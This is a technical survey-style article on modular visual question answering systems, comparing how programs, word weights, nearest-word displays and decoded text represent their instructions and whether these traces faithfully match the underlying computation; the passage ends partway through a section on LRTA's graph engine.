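# Readable instructions in modular visual question answering, and whether the text matches the computation

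## What is modular visual question answering, and what is a faithful trace?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form, in which people can ask about any part of an image and the answer is free text. They released about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images.

Many early systems put every question through the same network. One part turned the question into a list of numbers, another did the same for the image, and a classifier used both lists to choose an answer. Modular systems first turn the question into a series of named steps, such as finding objects or counting them, and then carry out each step with a small neural network called a module. A person can afterwards read the step names and look at what each step produced. These names and outputs, and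 anything similar that the system shows to people, make up its trace. A trace can read well and still misdescribe the computation that led to the answer.

### One network per question

In *Neural Module Networks* (2016), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues noted that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?" In a 2015 preprint of the work, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, they also noted that questions differ in how much processing they need. "Is this a truck?" requires one piece of information from the image, while counting the objects to the left of a toaster takes several steps, and there is no limit to how many steps a question can require. Vision researchers were already reusing the early layers of one trained network for other tasks, which suggested that intermediate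 results could be shared even where whole networks could not. So Andreas and colleagues built reusable modules and assembled a new network from them for each question.

A parser first maps the question to a program, an ordered or nested list of steps that some papers call a layout. Andreas and colleagues used an off-the-shelf grammar parser and kept the part of its output nearest the question word, which reduced "what color is the truck" to color(truck). Fixed rules then chose a module for each piece based on its place in the structure.

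Most of these modules pass attention maps to one another. An attention map is a grid of numbers laid over the image, with high values in the regions the module selects. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the program has five modules. One "attend" module maps the red shapes and another maps the circles, "re-attend[above]" shifts the circle map upward, "combine[and]" keeps the regions where both maps are high, and "measure[is]" checks whether anything remains. Later papers mostly use other names for these modules. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017), for example, calls attend "find", re-attend "transform", and classify, the module that outputs an answer such as a colour, "describe".

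The results on synthetic images made the idea attractive. On SHAPES, a set of yes/no questions about coloured shapes, Andreas and colleagues' system answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, while always giving the more common answer would score 63.0%. The system still answered 89.7% of the longest questions correctly when those questions were left out of its training data.

Photographs were harder, and the program described only part of the system that answered questions about them. The system averaged two predictions, one from the modules and one from a recurrent network that processed only the question. The recurrent network was included partly to supply sensible guesses, such as brown for the colour of a bear. On the VQA photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7% and the full system scored 54.8%. A reader who saw only the program and the attention maps would have missed the recurrent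 network, which accounted for the difference.

### Three datasets

Training or testing the steps requires more than questions and answers. The most useful additions are a gold program, which is the correct program for the question, and a scene graph, which describes the image with objects as nodes and their relations as edges. Researchers in this area often use three datasets.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 100,000 computer-rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders and about a million generated questions. Every question comes with a program that can be run on the image's scene graph to get the answer. The objects are deliberately easy to recognise, so that mistakes indicate faulty reasoning.

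For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated 22 million questions from the scene graphs of 113,000 photographs, then cut these down to a balanced set of 1.7 million on which guessing succeeds less often. The program for "What color is the apple on the white table?" selects the table, filters for white, follows the relation "on" to the apple, and queries the apple's colour.

NLVR2 uses human-written sentences and real photographs. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) collected its 107,292 examples in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*. Each example is a sentence and a pair of web photographs, and the system must judge whether the sentence is true of the pair. Each writer had to produce a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of two similar ones, so the wording alone does not reveal the answer.

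### Training from answers, and training with gold programs

In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) replaced the grammar parser with a learned program generator and called the rest of the system the execution engine. The generator computes a program from the question, $z = \pi(q)$, and the engine computes an answer from the image and the program, $a = \phi(x, z)$. The engine has one module for each function name. It connects the modules in the order each program gives, feeding each one's output into the next.

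Such a system can learn from final answers only. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) did this in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* by using a grammar parser to propose a few candidate layouts per question and rewarding the choice of layouts that led to right answers. Johnson and colleagues explain that this training is harder when the generator can write any program, because the generator has to find the right program before the functions mean anything, while the engine has to learn from programs that may not match the question.

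Training on gold programs improves accuracy considerably. Johnson and colleagues reached 96.9% on CLEVR with all 700,000 of its training programs and 88.6% with 9,000. Human workers scored 92.6% on a sample of the questions. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) used a different set of modules on CLEVR and reached 83.7% when training started from layouts derived from the gold programs, compared with 69.0% when the system had to search for layouts from scratch.

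But a gold program fixes only which modules run and in what order, not what each one computes. Even in their fully supervised version, Johnson and colleagues trained the modules on images, programs and answers, with no examples of what any single module should output. The names therefore reflect what the designers intended the modules to do more than what the modules are required to do. Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience" in their preprint. Before training, the module labelled "cat" is no more a recogniser of cats than of couches, and it has to learn to recognise cats. Hu and colleagues named their modules for "potential functionality" and did not restrict the modules' behaviour. Some names, however, are accurate by construction, such as that of the "and" module in *Learning to Compose*, which multiplies its input maps position by position.

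A developer can also supervise the results of individual steps. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *LRTA*, trained their system on GQA with the correct scene graph, instructions, objects at each step, and answer. This is far more supervision than most modular systems get, and it requires a dataset that supplies all of these labels.

### The hamburger question

*GraphVQA* (Liang, Jiang and Liu, 2021) provides a running example: "What is the red object left of the girl that is holding a hamburger?" Its solution moves across the scene graph from the hamburger to the small girl to the red tray. The LRTA poster by Liang, Niu and colleagues lists instructions for a yes/no version of the same question. Changing the last instruction to ask for a name, and removing the filter for "small", which isn't in the question above, gives a program with five steps.

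| Step | Instruction | What the step should select |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select: hamburger | the hamburger |
| 2 | Relate: girl, holding | the girl who is holding it |
| 3 | Relate: object, left | the objects to the left of the girl |
| 4 | Filter color: red | the red tray |
| 5 | Query: name | the tray again, giving the answer "tray" |

"Select" means assigning high values to a region of the picture in a system that uses an attention map, and assigning a high score to a node in one that uses a scene graph.

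A system should follow these steps, but it can reach "tray" in other ways. If the tray is the only red thing in the picture, a module that finds red things can answer without finding the girl or the hamburger. A system might not even need the picture. Hudson and Manning found that a network given only the questions answered 42.1% of GQA correctly. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the system followed the steps in the table. GraphVQA learns only from final answers, so nothing in its training ties the intermediate states to the path from hamburger to girl to tray, although the paper describes those states as reflecting the model's reasoning.

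### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The table above would be a very plausible trace for almost any system that answered "tray", but it would be faithful only if the system identified the hamburger and the girl on the way to that answer.

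In one of their examples, which is close to the systems discussed here, a developer adds a component that writes a textual explanation of the model's decision, and trains it on explanations written by people. They write that plausibility then dominates and "there is no faithfulness guarantee", because the training rewards text that resembles the human explanations, whatever the model did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation is possibly the worst outcome when a decision depends on the explanation, as when a judge takes it to be the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

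They also warn against taking a readable design as proof of faithfulness. They say that someone has to verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", and give the example of attention mechanisms, which researchers had treated as readable until tests cast doubt on them. People could easily make the same assumption about modular networks. They also reject two ways of measuring faithfulness. People's ratings of an explanation cannot measure it, because people do not know what the model did. Human-provided gold labels cannot measure it either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to describe the error, and so would score worse when compared with the right solution.

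Jacovi and Goldberg think a graded measure of faithfulness would be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will fail to match the model on some input, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. A graded measure would let a researcher judge whether a method is faithful enough for some purpose. The degree could vary between models, tasks or regions of the input. For instance, a trace of the hamburger system might be reliable for colours but not for "holding", or in pictures with one girl but not in pictures with three. They leave the exact measure as an open problem.

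### Three things that can be wrong

Applied to modular VQA, the worry about faithfulness splits into separate questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

A program is wrong for the question if, for example, the parser outputs "Relate: object, right" where the question has "left". The trace may still be faithful, since the engine may do exactly what the wrong program specifies. Program correctness is the easiest of the three to check because the parser's output can be compared with gold programs.

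*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term module-wise faithfulness for whether each module performs its named step. The paper measures this by how closely a module's output matches what a person would expect from its name and argument. The test supplies gold programs so that parser mistakes do not count against the modules, and the paper reports cases in which one module had taken over the work of another. Using human annotation as the standard is in tension with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule about gold labels. It is defensible because a person who reads "find[dogs]" will expect all the dogs, and the annotation checks the output against that expectation. However, a module that does search for dogs but misses a blurry one is penalized in the same way as a module that does something else entirely.

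In a system like that of Johnson and colleagues, the displayed function name also selects the module, so there is little room for the text to differ from what the engine receives. In LRTA, the engine receives a list of numbers for each step, called the instruction vector, and a separate decoder turns the same vector into words for people to read. No later part of the system uses those words, so they can be wrong without affecting the answer. For example, the decoder could print "Relate: girl, holding" for a vector that sends the engine to whichever person is nearest the hamburger. If the girl is the only person in the picture, the program is right, the step selects the right node and the answer is "tray", but the text misdescribes the vector. Revealing the mismatch would take a picture with a second person who is closer to the hamburger but not holding it.

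## How do these systems state their instructions in programs, word weights and concepts?

LRTA needs a decoder because its engine receives lists of numbers that people can't read. Other systems display their instructions without a decoder, as the program itself, the modules and question words with the highest weights, or the word whose vector is nearest to the instruction. Their papers give formulas for the engine's input, so readers can compare it with the display. The two match closely when the instruction is a function name from a fixed list. They can differ more when the engine receives a weighted mixture and the display shows only the largest part.

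### Programs made of function names

The program generator that Johnson and colleagues trained on CLEVR consists of two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The first reads the question and summarises it as a vector, and the second turns this vector into a list of function names, picking the highest-scoring name at each step. Some functions, such as "greater than", need two inputs, so a program is a tree, and the list gives each function before its inputs. The engine rebuilds the tree from the list. If the list is too short, the engine fills the gaps with the features of the whole image. If the list is too long, the engine discards the leftover functions, so a raw list can include functions that never ran.

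In the engine, a module with one input passes it through two convolutional layers, which compute the value at each position from the values around it, and then adds the result to the original input. A module with two inputs merges them first. Modules with the same number of inputs, such as those that filter for red and for blue, have the same design and differ only in their learned weights. No module receives the question, so all the engine's information about it comes from the function names and their order, which a person can also read.

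Johnson and colleagues also translated some predicted programs into English by hand. One question asked whether there were more matte blocks in front of the small yellow cylinder than red rubber spheres to the left of the large red shiny cylinder. A generator trained only on short questions produced a program with 15 functions, while the correct program has 20. According to the translation, the program compared the matte blocks with the large red shiny cylinders instead of the spheres. The system answered "no", but the right answer was "yes". Because the translation follows the program rather than the question, it shows where the mistake happened. But the translators worked from the function names, so the translation describes the computation correctly only if the modules do what their names suggest.

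An experiment in the same paper shows how a word in a program can mislead readers about what the system computes. Johnson and colleagues trained their system on a version of CLEVR in which some cylinders are red and no cube is. It answered 96.6% of new questions about such images correctly, but only 73.7% when cubes and cylinders swapped colours. They explain that training does not push a system that has never seen a red cube to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. The program would contain the word "red" whether the system had learned to detect the colour or the shape.

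A second limit of the display is that the list of functions is fixed and doesn't cover every question people ask. For example, "What color is the object with a unique shape?" would need a module for unique shapes, and there isn't one. When Johnson and colleagues collected questions about CLEVR images from people, their system answered 54.0% correctly, and 66.6% after they retrained the program generator on such questions. The retrained generator mapped new words such as "box" to existing modules. For questions that the functions could not express, it sometimes produced a close approximation and sometimes a program that seemed unrelated to the question. This limit is easier to notice than the first, because a person who reads the program can see that it doesn't match the question.

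The program also leaves out what the modules pass to one another. Each module outputs 128 numbers for every position on a 14-by-14 grid, and the design does not require these numbers to map the selected objects. Johnson and colleagues visualised these outputs indirectly by measuring how strongly the answer scores respond to a change at each position. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, found that such pictures are reasonable near the end of a program but unreliable for earlier steps. When they changed a later module from identifying colour to identifying size, the picture for an earlier step changed even though that step's output had not, so the picture partly reflects what later modules do with the output.

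Mascharka and colleagues kept the program generator and the set of functions but redesigned the modules. The modules that locate objects now output a single number between zero and one for each position, which can be viewed as a mask over the image. Most later modules multiply the image features by the mask they receive, so they have to use it. The "and" and "or" modules need no training, since they take the smaller or the larger of two mask values at each position. The system reached 99.1% on CLEVR, so making intermediate results readable did not reduce accuracy there. The computation still stops being readable before it reaches the answer, because the modules that query a colour or compare two sizes output many numbers per position, as in the earlier system.

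### Function names with a text input

The modules in the 2017 system of Hu and colleagues, End-to-End Module Networks, are more general. A single "find" module serves for every colour, shape and material, so it needs a second input that specifies what to find. The part of the system that predicts the program, which they call the layout policy, supplies both. It too consists of two recurrent networks. At each step it outputs the next module's name and a set of attention weights over the words of the question. The text input for module $m$ is the average of the word vectors under these weights:

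$$x_{txt}^{(m)} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i^{(m)} w_i$$

Here $T$ is the number of words in the question, $w_i$ is the vector that stands for word $i$, and $\alpha_i^{(m)}$ is the weight of that word. The weights for each module add up to one. The "find" module then computes its attention map from the image features $x_{vis}$ and the text input:

$$a_{out} = \mathrm{conv}_2\left(\mathrm{conv}_1(x_{vis}) \odot W x_{txt}\right)$$

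Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The text input strengthens some image features and weakens others at every position. The last layer then reduces the result to one number per position. For the hamburger question, the first step should be "find", with nearly all the weight on "hamburger".

A person sees the module's name and the question with the heavily weighted words highlighted. The engine receives the name and a weighted average of the word vectors. This average doesn't preserve word order, and it includes words whose weights are too small for the display to highlight. The soft weights helped accuracy. Hu and colleagues used the same CLEVR layouts to train an older design that builds a fixed word into each module. It scored 72.1%, while their own system scored 78.9% at the same stage of training.

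In one example from Hu and colleagues, a "find" module that should have located a metallic red thing also put weight on the word "right", which belongs to the next step. They suggest that the word lets "find" concentrate on the left half of the image, because the next module will look to the right of whatever "find" locates. If that is correct, the label "find: metallic red thing" would be incomplete, because the module also did part of the next step's work. This can happen because Hu and colleagues did not restrict what each module learns to do during training.

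In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) found the same thing in a more controlled setting. They built a dataset of yes/no questions about two characters and a spatial relation, such as whether the letter A is left of the letter B. Their system has three modules. The first two should each handle one character, and the third should handle the relation. When the system learned its own word weights, the third module settled on the relation word in typical successful runs. The first two settled on different characters but also kept a high weight on the relation word.

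Bahdanau and colleagues measured how well the modules divided the two characters between them:

$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X,Y\}} \; \max_{k \in \{1,2\}} \; \frac{\alpha_{k,w}}{1-\alpha_{k,R}}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the two characters, $R$ is the relation word, and $\alpha_{k,w}$ is the weight that module $k$ gives to word $w$. Dividing by $1-\alpha_{k,R}$ removes the effect of the weight on the relation word. The measure $\kappa$ is 1 if each character has a module to itself and 0 if both modules attend only to the same character. The system was then tested on pairs of characters that had not appeared together in training. In the hardest version, each first character had appeared with only one second character. The average error rate was 27%, and the runs that did well tended to have a high $\kappa$. When each first character had appeared with two second characters, nine runs out of ten were almost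 perfect, and in many cases the system answered well with a $\kappa$ of only about 0.6. The system can therefore be accurate on new combinations even when a reader would misinterpret its word weights.

In *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019) make the stronger objection that the text input lets the modules access the question without going through the function names. In an extreme case, the system could use the program "describe(find())" for every question and leave all the differences between questions to the text input. Hu and colleagues had reported 96.19% accuracy on SHAPES, the dataset of coloured shapes, for a version that learned its programs without any examples. They present this result as a success, which it is in terms of accuracy, but Vedantam and colleagues say that the version's programs stopped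 being compositional and "no longer carry the burden of explaining the observed answers".

### How many gold programs a readable program needs

The programs in these systems are readable largely because training included examples of readable programs. Hu and colleagues first converted CLEVR's gold programs into layouts with hand-written rules and trained the layout policy to imitate them. They then dropped the imitation and rewarded any layout that led to the right answer. This second stage raised accuracy from 78.9% to 83.7%, with the largest gain on questions that compare two colours (from 52.5% to 82.8%), so the layouts that people had supplied were not always the ones that worked best. In one example, the policy had added a "filter" module that removed attention from an empty part of the image before the final comparison, a step that a person would not list when working out the question.

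Johnson and colleagues found that a sample of the gold programs is enough for CLEVR. They trained the program generator on the sample, then trained the modules on the programs it predicted, and finally trained both together on answers. With 18,000 gold programs, the system came within two points of one that used all 700,000. CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so the generator had seen at most 4% of them and must have learned how to build the rest. Johnson and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it matched the gold program exactly. This may understate the quality of the predicted programs, because different programs can compute the same thing.

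Vedantam and colleagues reduced the number further by treating the program as a hidden variable, meaning something that the system must infer when the data doesn't supply it. With $q$ for the question, $z$ for the program, $a$ for the answer and $x$ for the image, their model is

$$p(q, z, a \mid x) = p(z)\, p(q \mid z)\, p(a \mid z, x)$$

The first factor is how likely a program is in general, the second is how likely the question is given the program, and the third is how likely the answer is given the program and the image. The answer depends on the question only through the program, which removes the shortcut they criticised in Hu and colleagues' system. The system can also train on questions without a gold program. It predicts a program and reconstructs the question from it, and training favours programs that allow a good reconstruction and resemble valid programs.

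With 1,000 gold programs, this system predicted 93.9% of CLEVR programs exactly, compared with 63.1% for the method of Johnson and colleagues trained on the same examples. However, the part of the system that evaluates whether a program is valid had trained on all of CLEVR's training programs, though without their questions. Because results varied a lot with the choice of examples, Vedantam and colleagues reported the best 15 of 20 runs for each method.

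One side experiment is more informative about readability than the main result. It used SHAPES, with gold programs for 10% of the questions, and removed the requirement that guessed programs resemble valid ones. The system became better at reconstructing questions from its programs, improving from 83.6% to 94.3%, but the share of correct programs fell from 60.2% to 23.1%. The programs now contained nearly everything about the question, but the function names seemed to have lost their usual meanings. A trained network could recover the question from these programs, while a person relying on the usual meanings would have misread most of them.

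In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reduced the number of gold programs for CLEVR to 100. Their method comes from a theory of how human languages become regular as each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. They periodically replace the program generator with a new one, which learns only briefly from the old one's programs. Regular patterns are easier to learn than exceptions, so they tend to survive. For modules of the kind that Johnson and colleagues used, this raised accuracy with 100 gold programs from 91.2% to 96.4%. However, on a test with new combinations of CLEVR's phrases, the same system scored from 26% to 95%, depending on the type of question. Vani and colleagues report that learning such programs without gold examples was still infeasible.

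| System | Gold programs paired with questions | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2017 system | none | 69.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2017 system | all | 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,000 | 95.4% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| Same method, run by Vedantam and colleagues | 1,000 | 75.7% |
| Vedantam and colleagues | 1,000 | 97.7% |
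| Vani and colleagues | 100 | 96.4% |

The last figure is for CLEVR's validation questions, and the others are for its test questions. The table gives answer accuracy, which can be high even when the programs are poor, as the SHAPES result of Hu and colleagues suggests.

Newer systems get their programs from large language models, which have already learned to write code. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) contrasts module networks, which need supervised training to choose their modules, with systems such as ViperGPT, in which a language model writes a Python program that calls existing vision software. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes programs for GQA and NLVR2. One example program in its prompt is for a sentence about seals in a pair of photographs. The program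 sends a VQA network separate questions about how many seals are in each photograph, whether they are touching, and whether they are face to face, then combines the answers in a logical expression. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) still uses a short functional program, which neural networks produce from the question and a logic solver uses to derive the answer.

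In the seal program, each instruction is an English question, and the module receives the same words that a person reads. But the module is now a complete VQA network. The unreadable part of the computation has moved from the instruction into that network, and the program doesn't show how the network counted the seals.

### Weighted modules and weighted words

Choosing one module at each step makes training difficult, because a small change to the layout policy usually changes no choice and so doesn't show which direction is better. Weighting several options instead lets training adjust the weights gradually, but the computation may no longer correspond to any single program. Bahdanau and colleagues tried this with two layouts for the same three modules, a tree and a chain, and averaged the answers under learned probabilities. In the hardest version of their test, one type of module ended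 training with a probability of 0.56 for the tree, and the system made errors on only 1.6% of the questions. Showing only the more probable layout would have left out almost half of what produced the answer.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, applied the idea to whole programs. Their system, Stack-NMN, has nine modules, including "find", "transform", "compare" and one that does nothing, for programs that need fewer steps than the system always runs. At each step a controller computes a weight for every module and a weight for every word in the question. Both sets of weights add up to one. The text input for step $t$ is

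$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{S} cv_{t,s}\, h_s$$

where $S$ is the number of words, $cv_{t,s}$ is the weight of word $s$ at this step, and $h_s$ is a vector for that word.

The engine runs all nine modules. They share a memory called a stack, in which each module takes its input maps from the top and puts its output map back on top. Every module starts from the same stack and produces its own updated version, and the engine averages the nine versions:

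$$A^{(t+1)} = \sum_{m} w_m^{(t)} A_m^{(t)}$$

Here $A_m^{(t)}$ is the content of the stack after module $m$ has run, and $w_m^{(t)}$ is that module's weight. Two modules produce answer scores. The system multiplies these scores by the module weights and sums them over all steps, so an early step can contribute directly to the answer.

For each step, the display shows the module with the highest weight, the most heavily weighted words, and an attention map. It omits the other eight modules and anything they contribute to the answer scores. In the 2017 system, each word's vector represented only that word. In Stack-NMN, $h_s$ comes from a recurrent network that reads the whole question forwards and backwards, so the vector at "red" can include information about "left" or "girl". Highlighting "red" therefore shows correctly where the weight went, but may not show all the information the module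 received.

Stack-NMN answered 93.0% of CLEVR questions correctly without gold layouts, compared with 69.0% for the 2017 system. Hu and colleagues report that Johnson and colleagues' system does not converge without these layouts. With them, Stack-NMN scored 96.5%.

The display shows only the top module, so how accurate the display is depends on how much the other eight modules matter. To check this, Hu and colleagues first measured the entropy of the module weights, which is zero when one module has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. The average was 0.082 without gold layouts, which corresponds to more than 98% of the weight on one module, and 0.000075 with them, or more than 99.99%. They then gave the top module all the weight at test time, so that the engine ran exactly the modules displayed. Accuracy on CLEVR's validation questions fell to 90.0% for the system without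 gold layouts and to 94.8% for the system with them.

This is one of the few direct tests of a readable instruction. On most questions, the program that people see is enough to produce the right answer, and Hu and colleagues conclude that Stack-NMN works much like earlier module networks at test time. Still, the system without gold layouts lost at least three points, so the hidden modules determined whether the answer was right on at least about one question in thirty. The average entropy cannot identify those questions. A step that divides its weight equally between two modules has an entropy of 0.69, so an average of 0.082 could mean that every step puts a little weight outside the top module, or that about one step in eight is an even split and the others put all their weight on one module.

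The result with gold layouts is harder to explain. Accuracy fell by almost two points, even though the average entropy was 0.000075, which means that at most about one step in nine thousand could have split its weight evenly between modules. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between training with soft weights and testing without them. Some modules with tiny weights may have had very large outputs, so removing them changed the result. If so, a module's weight is an imperfect guide to its importance, and a display that ranks modules by weight could omit an important one.

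The test covered only the module weights. An equivalent test for the words would keep only the highlighted words and measure accuracy again. Hu and colleagues did show the complete display to human evaluators to see whether it helped them predict the system's mistakes.

### Instructions shown as the nearest word

*Learning by Abstraction* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) introduced the Neural State Machine, which has no separate module for each kind of step. It predicts a scene graph from the image, then follows a series of instruction vectors to move attention from object to object along the graph's relations. It learned from GQA's questions and answers without the gold programs.

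The system has a vocabulary of 1,335 concepts, such as "cat", "red" and "holding", each with its own vector. The initial vectors come from GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which related words tend to lie close together. The system uses the concepts to describe the scene graph and to rewrite the question. The rewriting step, called tagging, compares each question word $w_i$ with every concept:

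$$P_i = \mathrm{softmax}(w_i^{T} W C)$$

$C$ is the matrix of concept vectors and $W$ is a learned matrix. The softmax function turns the similarity scores into positive weights that add up to one. $C$ also includes a default vector $c'$, meant for words such as "who" and "are" that match no concept. The system then replaces each word with a mixture:

$$v_i = P_i(c')\, w_i + \sum_{c \neq c'} P_i(c)\, c$$

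A word such as "apples" ends up close to the concept "apple", while "who" stays close to its original vector. This is meant to describe the question and the image in the same terms. When Hudson and Manning replaced the concepts with ordinary features, accuracy on GQA fell from 62.95% to 58.48%.

A recurrent network reads the rewritten words, and a second one then produces a vector $h_i$ for each reasoning step. (From here on, $i$ counts steps and no longer counts words.) The system turns each of these vectors into an instruction:

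$$r_i = \mathrm{softmax}(h_i V^{T})\, V$$

$V$ is the matrix whose rows are the rewritten words. The product $h_i V^T$ gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Multiplying the weights by $V$ gives the instruction, which is a weighted average of the question's words, much like the text input in the systems of Hu and colleagues.

The engine uses $r_i$ twice at each step. It first compares the vector with a set of property types, such as colour, material and relation, to estimate what kind of instruction it is. It then scores every object and every relation in the graph by how well it matches $r_i$. The new attention over objects combines the two sets of scores:

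$$p_{i+1} = r'_i\, p^{r}_{i+1} + (1 - r'_i)\, p^{s}_{i+1}$$

The term $p^{r}_{i+1}$ follows relations from the objects that currently have attention, and $p^{s}_{i+1}$ picks out objects by their own properties. The number $r'_i$, between zero and one, is the degree to which the instruction concerns a relation.

Hudson and Manning illustrate the system's reasoning by showing each instruction as the concept or word closest to $r_i$. This reduces a vector of 300 numbers to one item from a list, but the engine itself uses all 300 numbers.

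An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and the question has only two words, "holding", which is (1, 0), and "left", which is (0, 1). If $h_i$ is (2.20, 0), the word scores are 2.20 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.90 and 0.10, and the instruction, A, is (0.90, 0.10). If $h_i$ is (0.41, 0), the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, and the instruction, B, is (0.60, 0.40).

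Suppose a picture shows two girls, one holding the hamburger and one standing to its left, and all the attention is on the hamburger. To select which relation to follow, the engine scores each one by transforming its vector with a learned matrix and multiplying the result with the instruction. If the matrix doubles the second number, "holding" stays (1, 0) and "left" becomes (0, 2).

| | Instruction A | Instruction B |
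|---|---|---|
| Vector | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Distance to "holding" | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Distance to "left" | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| Word shown to people | holding | holding |
| Score of the girl holding the hamburger | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Score of the girl to its left | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Girl who gets more attention | the one holding it | the one to its left |

The display shows "holding" for both instructions, but this is correct only for A. It is wrong for B because the display measures plain distance, while the engine uses a learned comparison that gives the second number more importance. B is about four times as far from "holding" as A is, so printing the distance or the second-closest word would at least show readers that B is less clear.

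Research on language models has raised a more extreme version of this problem. A continuous prompt is a series of vectors trained to make a language model perform a task well, and people have tried to interpret such prompts by finding the words nearest to each vector. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that, for any text of a given length, some continuous prompt has that text as its nearest words and works almost as well as the best one. The text could be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it.

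The Neural State Machine's instructions are more constrained, because each must be an average of the words in the question after tagging. For the hamburger question, an instruction is therefore unlikely to have "giraffe" as its nearest word. A wrong display would more probably show a different word from the same question, or show the right word but omit an important second one. Such errors are hard to spot because every displayed word looks relevant.

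The final classifier, which chooses the answer, also receives information about the question from outside the instructions. Its inputs are a summary of the objects that have attention at the end and a vector for the whole question, so some of what determines the answer can bypass the instructions. Hudson and Manning also trained a version that predicts the answer from the scene graph without moving attention through it. This version answered 55.41% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.95% for the full system, so many GQA questions evidently do not require a sequence of steps. The full system may well rely on its instructions more than this comparison suggests, since the reduced version was trained separately.

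## How does LRTA decode instruction vectors into text?

LRTA ("Look, Read, Think, Answer") has a trained decoder that writes a phrase for each instruction vector, such as "Relate: girl, holding". The Neural State Machine instead shows each instruction as the nearest word from a list. Liang and colleagues presented LRTA in 2020 as a transparent system that gives people something to read at every step. No later part of the system uses the decoded phrases.

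In the workshop version of the paper, Liang and colleagues illustrate the system with the question "Is there any red object left of the girl that is holding a hamburger?" Their figure shows the answer, "Yes, there is a red tray," and four instructions, which are the same as the first four in the earlier table.

### Look: the scene graph

The first part of LRTA finds the objects in the image with a detector called DETR. DETR contains a transformer, a type of network in which every item in a set can draw on every other item. It outputs a fixed number of object vectors:

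$$[o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_N] = \mathrm{DETR}(I)$$

Here $I$ is the image and $N$ is 100, however many objects the image contains. Small networks decode each vector into a class such as "girl", a bounding box, and attributes such as "red". Spare vectors get the label "no object". For the relations, LRTA computes an edge vector for every ordered pair of objects:

$$e_{i,j} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathrm{FeedForward}(o_i \oplus o_j))$$

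The symbol $\oplus$ joins vectors end to end, FeedForward is a small network, and LayerNorm rescales the result. With 100 object vectors, there are 9,900 ordered pairs. Another network labels each edge vector with a relation such as "holding", or "no relation".

These labels form a readable scene graph, but Liang and colleagues pass the object and edge vectors to the engine, not the labels. The names in the displayed graph are therefore side outputs too. One possible exception is a pruning step that appears in a diagram in the workshop version but is not explained in the text. This step may use the "no object" and "no relation" labels to decide which vectors to keep.

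### Read: the instruction vectors and their text

A second transformer turns the words of the question, $q_1$ to $q_Q$, into $M$ instruction vectors, one for each step that the engine will carry out:

$$[i_1, i_2, \ldots, i_M] = \mathrm{Transformer}(q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_Q)$$

The instruction decoder, which is also a transformer, then writes each vector as text. Liang and colleagues describe it in one sentence and give no equation. In their notation, it would be

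$$t_m = \mathrm{Decoder}(i_m)$$

where $t_m$ is the phrase for step $m$. If the vector is the decoder's only input, as their description suggests, the decoder cannot copy words from the question. To write "Relate: girl, holding", it has to get all three words from the numbers in $i_2$.

The engine receives the vectors "rather than the human-readable text", so after training, deleting the decoder or making it print the same phrase at every step would not change LRTA's answers.

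### Think: selecting nodes

The engine is a graph neural network, which updates its information about each node from the nodes connected to it. At step $m$ it treats each node in turn as the central node and computes a feature vector for each neighbour $k$:

$$f_k^m = \mathrm{FeedForward}(o_k \oplus e_{k,\mathrm{central}} \oplus h_{m-1} \oplus i_m)$$

The inputs are the neighbour's object vector $o_k$, the edge vector $e_{k,\mathrm{central}}$ between the neighbour and the central node, the history vector $h_{m-1}$ from the previous step, and the current instruction vector $i_m$. The engine averages these features over the $K$ neighbours to get a context vector for the central node:

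$$c_{\mathrm{central}}^m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k^m$$

A classifier then gives the central node a score for whether it should be selected at this step:

$$s_{\mathrm{central}}^m = \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{FeedForward}(o_{\mathrm{central}} \oplus c_{\mathrm{central}}^m \oplus i_m))$$

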